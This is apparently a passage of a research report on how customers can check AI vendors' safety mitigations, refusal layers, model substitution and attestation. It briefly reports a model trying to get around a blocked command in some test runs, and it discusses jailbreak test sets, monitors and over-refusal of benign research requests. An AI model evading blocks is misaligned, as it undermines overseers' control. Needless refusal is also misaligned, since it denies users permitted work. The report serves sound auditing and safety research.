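On the API, by contrast, a flagged request is refused by default, and another model answers only if the developer has arranged it. Developers can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of request. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as options. Some types of request, such as asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, have no recommended fallback, and the refusal stands.

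The response always names the model that answered, but a developer has to look in the right place:

- A refusal arrives with the same web status code as a successful answer, so software that only watches for errors will miss it.
- After one fallback, the API can send later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses name the model but lack the marker that normally shows where one model handed over to another.
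- The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so one part of an application may get an answer from Opus while another part gets a refusal.

People who use the developer's application see only what the developer passes on. Anthropic can tell the developer about every switch, and the end user may still think that Fable wrote the answer.

Anthropic's billing rules also give some information about error rates, which its system cards mostly omit. If a classifier refuses a request before the model has written anything, the developer pays only if the refusal concerns biology, help with building competing models, or extraction of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's explanation, as of September 2026, is that it measures few false positives in these categories. Cybersecurity refusals at that stage are free, which suggests that the cybersecurity classifier makes more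 mistakes. This is evidence from production, though not an error rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives a different rule, under which developers pay for no refusals that come before any output, so anyone budgeting from that page would expect a smaller bill.

The Fable 5 system card disclosed that, for requests aimed at developing frontier language models, a mitigation would originally "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. The published list was accurate, so a careful reader knew that the mitigation existed. But when Fable gave them a poor answer about training a model, they couldn't tell whether the mitigation had caused it. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the mitigation visible.

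### Changes after publication

OpenAI's change log for the Astra card has six entries, dated from 9 to 29 September 2026. One concerns HealthBench, which tests how well models answer health questions. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores to correct a misconfiguration in the earlier evaluation. The card now gives a score of 64.7, adjusted for answer length, on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' work.

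The card doesn't include the old scores or a description of the misconfiguration. A hospital that chose Astra in the 19 days between publication and correction could learn from the log that the number it relied on was wrong, but it would need its own saved copy of the original card to find out whether the number was too high or too low, and by how much.

OpenAI kept a better record of its alignment tests. It ran updated versions of several of them, left the original results in the main text, and put the new results in an appendix, so readers can compare the two without having saved an earlier copy of the document. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one, while Astra made no attempt on either.

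The log records changes to the document, not to the running service. OpenAI plans to keep calibrating its mitigations to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and it could loosen the action monitor without updating the card.

Models can also change under the same name. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. A customer who compares GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the Astra card with those in Sol's own card may therefore be comparing two versions of the model, as well as two versions of the tests.

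### One request, four configurations

Suppose a security team has found a flaw in its own web server. It asks Astra to write a working exploit and run it on a test machine, to show that the flaw is serious. The table shows what happens to this request in four configurations, all of which the team would know as GPT-6 Astra.

| Mitigation | Codex, standard access | Chat Completions API, standard access | Codex, Daybreak Blue | Amazon Bedrock |
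|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | applies | applies | applies, with fewer refusals of authorised defensive work | should apply, because it is in the weights |
| Misuse filter | applies | should apply, since OpenAI says it scans all conversations | applies, with looser limits | unclear |
| Monitor for unwanted actions | applies, and the user may be able to review a pause | does not apply | applies, and the user may be able to review a pause | unclear |
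| Account enforcement | applies, with unpublished thresholds | applies, and can target one end user if the developer sends an identifier | applies, with unpublished thresholds | unclear which company enforces |

Given the 2.4% completion rate, the request will probably fail in Codex with standard access. The team may not know which layer stopped it, or whether OpenAI has put its account under the stricter boundary. Repeatedly rewording the request could make things worse, because OpenAI treats repeated attempts at some kinds of exploit work as a warning sign.

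The exploit is probably just as hard to obtain through Chat Completions. Because the interface limits tool use, the team would probably have to run the exploit itself, so the missing monitor may matter little for this job.

Astra will probably succeed under Daybreak Blue, since it completed 92% of similar tasks under that tier. But the monitor is still on, and an exploit run against a test server can look like an attack on a real one, so the team may have to review a pause and confirm that it owns the server.

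On Bedrock, the team can rely only on the refusal training. OpenAI says the filter covers "all conversations", but that may not include conversations that run through Amazon, and it is equally unclear whether the action monitor covers them. The team also needs to ask whether Daybreak Blue applies to its Amazon account. If it doesn't, the model could refuse work that OpenAI has approved the team to do.

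## Which mitigations can a customer confirm by testing?

A customer can confirm a mitigation by testing only if it changes something the customer sees. A black-box test, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, reveals refusals, as well as blocks that the vendor labels. It reveals monitoring and account bans only when they affect the customer, and it cannot reveal the security around the model's weights.

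### What is visible from outside

| Mitigation | What a customer can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Refusals in the model's own words | Whether a classifier would also have caught the request |
| Classifiers against misuse | Errors, labelled blocks, delayed or interrupted answers | The thresholds |
| Access tiers | Which permitted tasks succeed | How the vendor assigns accounts to tiers |
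| Monitoring of the model's own actions | A pause or an alert | Whatever the monitor missed |
| Offline monitoring and account enforcement | A warning, restriction or ban | Any review that led to no action |
| Protection of the weights | Nothing | Everything |

In its guide to safety checks for developers, OpenAI says it may hold back a streamed answer from a suspicious user while it runs extra checks, and that no text arrives if the checks fail. An end user OpenAI has cut off gets an "identifier blocked" error. A developer who logs errors and response times can gather some evidence that a layer outside the model is running. A delay alone is weak evidence, because busy servers also cause delays.

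Access tiers are the easiest mitigation to confirm when the difference between them is large. Astra's success rate at exploit-writing, for example, rises from 2.4% to 92% under Daybreak Blue. A security team with Daybreak Blue could try ten exploit-writing tasks on its own software, with and without the looser tier. If the tasks resemble OpenAI's, the team should expect about nine successes with it and probably none without it, so even five tasks would be enough to confirm the difference. Running the same ten tasks through Amazon Bedrock would show whether OpenAI's approval also applies to the team's Amazon account.

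The hardest mitigation to detect is one that makes answers worse without refusing, like the one Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5. Counting refusals would not have revealed it. According to the system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), the model would also not fall back to another model, so checking which model had answered wouldn't have helped either.

### Testing within the vendor's rules

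Customers could test a filter by sending it things it should block, but vendors restrict this. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They allow model evaluation and benchmarking in a passage about training other models. The policies don't define unsolicited safety testing, so it isn't clear how far a customer's own benchmark can go. They probably permit a benchmark made of ordinary work requests, but almost certainly not one made of jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits deliberately bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking, without prior authorisation. It also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud reseller.

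A safer test uses permitted requests near a policy boundary. A hospital could ask for a textbook explanation of how a respiratory virus enters cells, or which precautions a laboratory needs when it handles patient samples. These questions are harmless, but they are on a subject that biology filters screen. If a labelled block comes back, the hospital has learned that a filter is on for its account and is blocking legitimate work. If every question is answered, the hospital cannot tell whether the filter is well calibrated or off.

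Even permitted requests carry some risk, because automated systems make mistakes. Anthropic says a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", but it may throttle, suspend or terminate accounts it suspects of violations. Under the GPT-5 process described in OpenAI's guide, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can block a single end user instead if the developer sends safety identifiers, but it can't currently unblock an identifier. A company that wants to test should therefore get written permission first and keep the test traffic under a separate identifier. It can appeal if OpenAI gets the enforcement wrong, but its product may stay offline in the meantime.

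*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that the implied threat of bans discourages independent safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting software flaws, published a partial remedy called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims.

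The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A bank that adopts it for a chatbot built on an OpenAI model presumably can't waive OpenAI's rules for that model. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, which customers can look for. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network, and Anthropic wants notice before a researcher publishes a vulnerability. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI launched in March 2026 excludes jailbreaks, although the company periodically runs private campaigns that researchers can apply to join.

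### Which layer stopped the request?

Even if a customer has permission to send bad requests and finds that the system stops nearly all of them, the customer may not know which mitigation stopped them.

Say that the model refuses a share *r* of bad requests, and that a classifier blocks a share *c* of the rest. A bad request gets through only if both layers miss it, so the share that the system stops is

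1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

If *r* is 0.915 and *c* is 0.80, 8.5% of requests get past the model and 20% of those also get past the classifier, which is 1.7% of the total. The system therefore stops 98.3%. A system with a much weaker model (*r* = 0.59) and a much better classifier (*c* = 0.9585) also stops 98.3%, because 41% of requests get past the model but only 4.15% of those get past the classifier. A customer who measures 98.3% can't tell these systems apart, and either layer alone could also produce that result.

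If the customer moves to a surface where the classifier isn't running, the system with the stronger model would still stop 91.5% of the requests, while the other would stop 59%.

The formula also requires *c* to be the classifier's success rate on requests that the model fails to refuse. A vendor is more likely to report the success rate on all harmful requests, and using that number instead assumes that the two layers fail independently. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this assumption with 647 harmful requests and openly available models and monitors. On the version of the test set that the model answered most often, four text-based monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

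One of these monitors flagged 40% of all the requests but only about 26% of those that the model answered. The model itself refused 47%, so multiplying the two overall miss rates (60% and 53%) predicts that the pair would stop about 68% of requests, but they stopped about 61%. Adding monitors didn't help much, because 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than independent failures would predict. Vendors' private classifiers may do better, but a customer can't rely on an estimate made by multiplying published miss rates.

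The classifier's share of refusals can also vary widely while the total number of refusals changes little. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) kept the filter, the models and the harmful requests the same and changed what the filter read. The filter's share of the refusals was 0%, 41–45% or 99% in three settings that would look identical in a results table. In another comparison, one filtered system refused 100 of 100 requests and another refused 91. The filter produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second, where the model produced all 91.

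Zhang and colleagues could count these separately because they ran the filter themselves and knew the exact sentence it returned when it blocked something. Outsiders usually don't know that sentence, although it helps if blocks are labelled. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, while the other models it analysed relied overwhelmingly on other moderation. But labels have limits. LatchBio explains in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that its refusal benchmark couldn't separate closed vendors' classifiers from their other system-level safeguards.

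Tests of whole products have the same problem. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared how general chatbots and companion apps respond to people in crisis. Grok 4.3 produced at least five warning flags in 82.5% of trials, against 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. These results can help someone choose a chatbot, but they don't confirm or refute any particular entry on a vendor's list, because the data couldn't show whether the failures came from training, system prompts, product design or other controls.

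### How many requests does a test need?

Customers need large tests to show that failures are rare. If a system fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 100 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one of them fails.

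*BioFirewall* (2026) gives a worked example for a tool that screens AI-written plans for genome engineering. The tool refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but the 95% upper bound on its false-refusal rate was 1.03%, so the test narrowly failed to show that the rate was below 1%.

That calculation also assumes independent trials, but the 288 plans came from fixed templates with different genes and cell types filled in, so they showed little about how the tool would respond to other phrasing. A customer who sends 3,000 variations of one question has the same problem. Asking each question only once can also miss failures, because a model may refuse on one attempt and answer on the next. Karne asked for eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if the model complied even once.

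Sampling error also matters when failures are common. If a customer runs 100 requests and the system refuses about 91.5% of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. Quadrupling the test to 400 requests would only halve the margin.

### Could a customer check OpenAI's 91.5%?

For the cyber jailbreak prompts, the system card gives 91.5% for Astra (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts there, but the interval widths imply roughly 350. The intervals are too far apart for luck in the choice of prompts to explain the difference.

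The choice of test can explain some of the gap, though. OpenAI instructed other AI models to write prompts that would get past GPT models. It describes the older models' low scores as expected, because the set was designed to jailbreak them. The gap would probably be smaller on prompts that weren't tailored to Sol's generation. OpenAI did guard against another form of bias by using an attacker model for half of the prompts that it hadn't used for training data. This makes it less likely that Astra merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

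A customer can't reproduce the result because OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or the grader that decided what counted as unsafe help. A stricter or looser grader could move the score by several points. OpenAI also turned off the production filters for this test, which a customer can't do, so even with the prompts a customer would measure only the combined effect of the layers.

Writing a new set of jailbreak prompts wouldn't solve this. The new prompts could be easier or harder than OpenAI's, so the customer's score wouldn't refute the claim or do much to confirm it. Running them would also break OpenAI's rules unless the customer had permission. Testers with privileged access can see which stage blocked a request, but ordinary customers can't.

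### What a customer's own test set can show

A private test set is more useful for comparing a service with its own earlier behaviour. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) is a good example to follow. Every two weeks, the study's system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social topics, in English and Chinese. It also ran the passages through OpenAI's separate moderation tool. Because the passages came from an encyclopaedia, nobody had to request anything dangerous.

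Refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, which matched OpenAI's stated policy. GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related passages rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues could show when the behaviour changed but could only speculate about why.

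Refusal rates can rise in one model version and fall in the next. In the riskiest tenth of the real conversations that *RAW* (2026) analysed, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of requests, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 42%, and the January 2024 version refused 26%. The versions weren't all sent the same prompts, so some of the difference may come from what people asked. A customer can avoid this problem by sending the same prompts to every version.

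The other test settings also have to stay the same. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, and used an identical protocol for newer versions released during the study. All conversations went through an API with no system prompt. This makes the versions comparable, but the results may not apply to the companies' own apps, which have extra instructions and filters. A customer should test the app or API it uses, and record the date, model name and access tier with each run.

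Excessive blocking is easier to test than missed attacks, because the test requests are legitimate. But where blocking is rare, detecting even a large relative change takes a few hundred prompts. At the rates SecureBio measured on harmless biology requests, a customer who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would see about five wrong refusals in 100 requests instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. In 300 requests, the customer would see about 14 instead of three and would probably notice.

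Outside tests suggest that refusal rates are worth measuring. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) sent identical biological research prompts to 19 frontier models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider was a strong predictor of refusal. Anthropic's API was associated with about 21 times the odds, though with large uncertainty. LatchBio found that APIs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific queries more often than test requests with a hidden biosecurity risk, so a high refusal rate can mean that a filter is blocking the wrong things.

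A customer should measure both how often a system permits harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Weidener and Brkić used Youden's *J*, which is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of benign requests refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* likewise describes a good system as one that refuses dangerous requests and permits benign ones. In OpenAI's own results, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreak set, compared with 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

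The customer also needs a reliable way to recognise a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is easy but can be very inaccurate. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) re-examined 28,000 answers to harmless requests from systems with added defences. A keyword search had flagged 7,532 of them as refusals, but a more careful audit estimated that there were about 138. Keywords also miss refusals that use unexpected wording, and a yes-or-no count misses partial answers. Of the 18 models that Weidener and Brkić checked for partial answers, half sometimes hedged but still helped with dual-use requests. A person should therefore read a sample of the answers from each run, especially when the score has changed.

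If refusals jump between runs and the grader is the same, something about the service has probably changed. The vendor may have moved a threshold or put the account under a stricter setting, or a different model may be running under the same name.

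## Can a customer tell whether the documented model is the one answering?

A system card describes a named model, so it is of little use to a customer whose requests go to a different one. Researchers use the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider, either the vendor or a reseller, serves another model or an altered version under the advertised name. A documented fallback, such as Fable's switch to Opus 4.8, isn't substitution, because the response includes the name of the model that answered.

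A provider that replaces the documented model usually does so to save money, by running a smaller model or a *quantized* one, which stores the weights at lower precision. Substitution can also be fairly innocent, as when a busy provider sends some requests to a less loaded model.

The best evidence that customers sometimes get a different model from the one documented concerns unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer one model) from three services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Harmfulness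 scores ranged from somewhat below the official model's score to nearly double it. The study excluded documented channels such as Microsoft Azure, so these rates don't apply to them.

Vendors can also serve degraded answers by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

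### The problem, stated formally

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, therefore state the problem in terms of probabilities. For a prompt *x*, the advertised model defines a distribution P_spec(y|x) over possible outputs *y*. The service that the customer pays for has its own distribution, P_actual(y|x). The auditor collects outputs from the service and has to choose between two hypotheses:

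H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt *x*

H₁: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some prompt *x*

An auditor can wrongly accuse an honest provider or miss a real substitution. A test's *power* is its chance of catching a real substitution. A test that flags 5% of honest providers and 5% of dishonest ones is useless for telling them apart.

Cai and colleagues considered four tactics a dishonest provider might use. It could quantize the model and hope nobody notices the small difference. It could send only some requests to the substitute model. It could recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model. Or it could withhold log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word).

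Tests that use only the text of the answers did badly:

- A classifier trained to recognise a model's style had reached about 98% accuracy between different models in earlier work. Between a model and its quantized version, it scored about 50%, the same as guessing.
- Models asked to identify themselves usually named their family and developer, but gave reliable details of size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked.
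- Benchmarks barely moved. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 77.84% after quantization.
- A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a batch of the service's answers with a batch from the real model, worked on some large models when the provider replaced every answer. When only 20% came from the quantized version, its power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

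Comparing log probabilities was the most sensitive software test, but the auditor needs the model's weights and a provider willing to share its log probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic's API didn't return them.

The same experiments exposed a problem with H₀, which, taken literally, is false for nearly every honest provider. With randomness turned off, a service and a local copy of the same model should produce identical text, but across 100 prompts they never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

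### Ranking answers against a local copy

In June 2025 Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that is harder for a provider to notice. It works like this:

1. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt to the service once, and to a local copy of the advertised model 100 times.
2. The local copy scores all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, it checks how high that token ranked in its own list of likely next tokens, and it averages the logarithms of those ranks.
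3. The auditor finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones, as a number *r* between 0 and 1.
4. After 100 prompts, the auditor tests whether the values of *r* are spread evenly.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A different model's answers tend to bunch up. To measure the bunching, the auditor sorts the *n* values and compares each with its place on an even grid:

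ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

A large ω² means the spread is too uneven to be due to chance. Each prompt goes to the service only once and looks like normal traffic, so the provider can't easily pick out the audit and send its prompts to the real model.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. The averages were between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits. For two of the three models quantized to 8 bits, they were about 0.05, the level that false alarms alone would produce. The test did much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that jailbreaks the model, with averages of 0.86 or higher.

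The test flagged two commercial providers of Llama 3.2 in more than 96% of trials, but flagged the same model run locally on a different type of chip in only 9%. This is good evidence that the providers' outputs differed from the reference, but it doesn't show why, and the reason can be trivial. In the same experiments, the MMD test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer.

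### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for differences between honest providers. Providers choose their own temperature (how random the answers are), repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. The test therefore replaces the single P_spec with a set of legitimate configurations, and an honest provider only has to match one of them.

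First, the auditor runs the claimed model locally to score how surprising each answer is. For each token at position *t*, *s* is the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token), *H* is the surprisal the model would expect on average, and σ² is its variance. At temperature *T*, the score for the whole answer is

z(T) = Σ [sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T)] / √[Σ σₜ²(T)]

A score near zero means the answer is typical of the model, and a large positive score means the model would rarely write it. The auditor then picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This absorbs shifts that affect the whole batch, such as an honest provider's use of a higher temperature. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations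 and uses the one that produces the most high-scoring answers.

Suppose an auditor sends 200 requests and the provider gives 10% of them to a cheaper model. About 20 answers (usually between 12 and 28) come from the substitute, but the auditor doesn't know which. The substitution is hard to detect by testing the whole batch, because about 180 of the answers are genuine. If the substitute's answers land at the 70th percentile on average, instead of the 50th, the average for the batch rises only to the 52nd. The ordinary random error in an average of 200 answers is also about two points. An honest provider with slightly unusual settings could cause the same shift.

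Counting odd answers avoids some of this dilution. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the threshold was 7, so the audit needed at least eight odd answers. If none of the genuine answers is odd, eight of the 20 or so substitutes must be. When the substitute was the model's previous release, the test caught it in 33% of simulated audits with short answers and 69% with longer ones, which gave the test more text to work with. For Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B-it, with a cheaper model from the same family as the substitute, the figures were 89% and 100%. Versions of MMD and the rank-based test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest differences, caught none of these substitutions when answers were short.

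Sending more requests makes detection much more likely. With 400 requests, about 40 answers come from the substitute, and detection on the Qwen model rises to 62% for short answers and 93% for long ones. If the provider substitutes only 5% of 200 requests, about 10 answers come from the substitute. Nearly all of them have to stand out for the test to detect the substitution, and with short answers it does so in 9% of cases.

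The study collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 endpoints that it classed as honest. The highest false-alarm rate among those 26 was 6.9%. The study based this classification on the providers' documentation and a short test, so it could be wrong for some. Another endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and short-answer audits flagged it 79% of the time and long-answer audits 99%. An auditor who gets a positive result should therefore read the provider's documentation before accusing the provider.

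Passing the audit doesn't prove that the documented model is answering, either. The test caught the previous Qwen release at most 7% of the time when it ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, even when it was substituted in a quarter of 400 requests. The audits were also simulations that mixed answers from known models, so they don't show how well the test would detect a provider trying to evade it.

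### Closed models have no independent copy

An audit with API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a GPU. Both API-TAIL and the rank-based test require the auditor to run a copy of the advertised model. Anyone can download Qwen or Gemma and do this, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let customers download Astra, Claude or Gemini, so customers can't use either test on those models.

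Customers who buy through a reseller can also use the vendor's own API as the trusted copy. MMD needs only text from that copy. *KBF* (2026) takes the same approach with questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, because most models give the same answers about common facts and inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. It detected all 155 substitutions in a controlled test and raised no false alarms on 16 controls with no substitution. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, mostly ones advertised as expensive proprietary models. A company that uses Astra through Amazon Bedrock could compare its answers with those from OpenAI's API.

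The settings have to match before a customer can tell whether a different model is answering. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that audits with 80 requests flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But the audits also flagged 61% of cases in which the model was the same and only its reasoning effort had changed between the lowest and highest settings.

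A customer who buys directly from the vendor can sample the service's answers (P_actual) but not the documented model's (P_spec), because the service being audited is the only source of Astra's answers. The customer can roughly check the service against the scores in the system card, since a much weaker model would probably score well below them. This check is unlikely to reveal quantization or partial substitution, and an undisclosed temperature setting could also explain a small shortfall.

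A customer can detect a change in the model. Chauvin and colleagues look for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature setting, most prompts give the same first token every time, but a border input sometimes gives one of the two and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same token every time.

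The auditor sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and later checks collect only three answers to each. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public changelog, which showed that the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

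The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock models that hide their reasoning, because the auditor couldn't see the first token of output. It may fail on closed reasoning models for the same reason. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to work around such limits by checking the reasoning summaries that some services show users.

Even a perfect change detector couldn't confirm that the model answering is the one the card describes. If the vendor served the wrong model from the first day, the detector would report no problem until the vendor corrected the mistake, and would then raise an alarm.

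| Test | What the auditor needs | Closed model through a reseller | Closed model from its vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights | Not possible | Not possible |
| Counting odd answers | The weights | Not possible | Not possible |
| MMD | Text from a trusted copy | Possible, with the vendor's API as the trusted copy | Not possible |
| Questions near the limit of the model's knowledge | A trusted API | Possible, with the vendor's API as the trusted copy | Not possible |
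| Border inputs | The service's own earlier answers | Shows change only | Shows change only |

### The right model with the wrong filters

A test that identifies the model doesn't check the classifiers around it. These tests mostly use ordinary prompts, which rarely trigger a misuse filter. If a filter blocks one ordinary request in 1,000, a test of 200 requests has an 82% chance of triggering no blocks, the same result it would give with the filter off.

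The rank-based test caught hidden jailbreak prompts because a system prompt can affect every answer. A classifier affects only the answers it blocks, and offline monitoring affects none. A reseller could therefore leave out most of the mitigations on the vendor's list, and an auditor could still correctly conclude that it runs the genuine model.

### Attestation

Attestation gives the customer direct evidence about the software, instead of clues from its answers. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor where even the server's owner can't read or alter a running program. It also relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

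Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could build an AI service this way:

1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and records a hash of its core startup software.
2. The startup software checks the disk that holds the inference program, which runs the model. A changed program would therefore fail the check.
3. The inference program checks the hash of the model's weights. It also creates an encryption key, so that customers can tell they are connected to this program and not to something in between.
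4. The hardware signs a report of what it measured. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

The signature shows that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular hash. This is useful only if the customer knows which software has that hash. If the provider publishes the source code, anyone can read it, build the program and compute the hash.

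A closed model's weights can stay private. The advertised name then stands for one particular hash of the weights, and attestation shows that the same weights are answering each time. Those weights can be connected to the system card only if somebody also records their hash during the tests that the card reports.

In principle, a vendor could attest its classifiers too. It could include the filtering program in the measured software and keep the thresholds in a private file, publishing only the file's hash. Customers would then know that the filter was on for their requests and when its settings had changed, without learning the settings. They would still need tests to find out whether the filter works.

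The slowdown seems manageable. On one GPU with a small Llama model, protection reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% with a single request. Frontier models run across many chips, so their slowdown could differ.

Customers still have to trust the hardware maker and trust that nobody has broken the chip's protections or extracted its keys. Someone competent also has to read the published code, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is any good. Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected environment, so it doesn't cover staff decisions about whom to ban.

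### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already offers attestation to ordinary users. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Converge Digest reports that Apple devices send these requests only to servers running Apple-approved software that the device can verify cryptographically. Apple publishes the runnable software, along with data from a log of releases. According to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*, researchers can also examine live servers in a special research mode. The device checks the software automatically, so its owner doesn't need to understand cryptography.

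In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run on Google Cloud, with NVIDIA chips. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), both at Google, describe the platform that Google and NVIDIA built to meet Apple's requirements. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert provides attestation independent of Google's verification, so users don't have to rely only on the company that owns the servers. As of July this was still a preview, with an updated security guide due later in the year.

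Apple built the system for privacy, so it is designed to show what happens to a user's data, not whether a list of mitigations is in force. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists stateless computation among the system's core requirements, meaning that the servers keep nothing after they answer. This rules out the offline monitoring that many vendors list, but a vendor could also attest a service that keeps records.

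The models on Google Cloud are Apple's own, although Apple built them with technology behind Gemini, so the arrangement gives a Gemini customer no evidence about Gemini. But it shows that a large company can attest a commercial AI service on another company's servers. A buyer who wants the same from a frontier vendor should ask for an attestation report that covers both the weights and the classifiers, and a system card that includes the matching hashes.

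### Linking the tested system to the deployed one

In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (August 2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, argues that outsiders can't confirm that the frontier model they use is the one that was evaluated, or that the published test transcript is complete. Tang compares frontier models with operating systems, whose makers commonly give each component a hash. Two copies of an operating system with the same list of hashes have the same contents, but the contents of "Model 4.5" may differ from one day to another.

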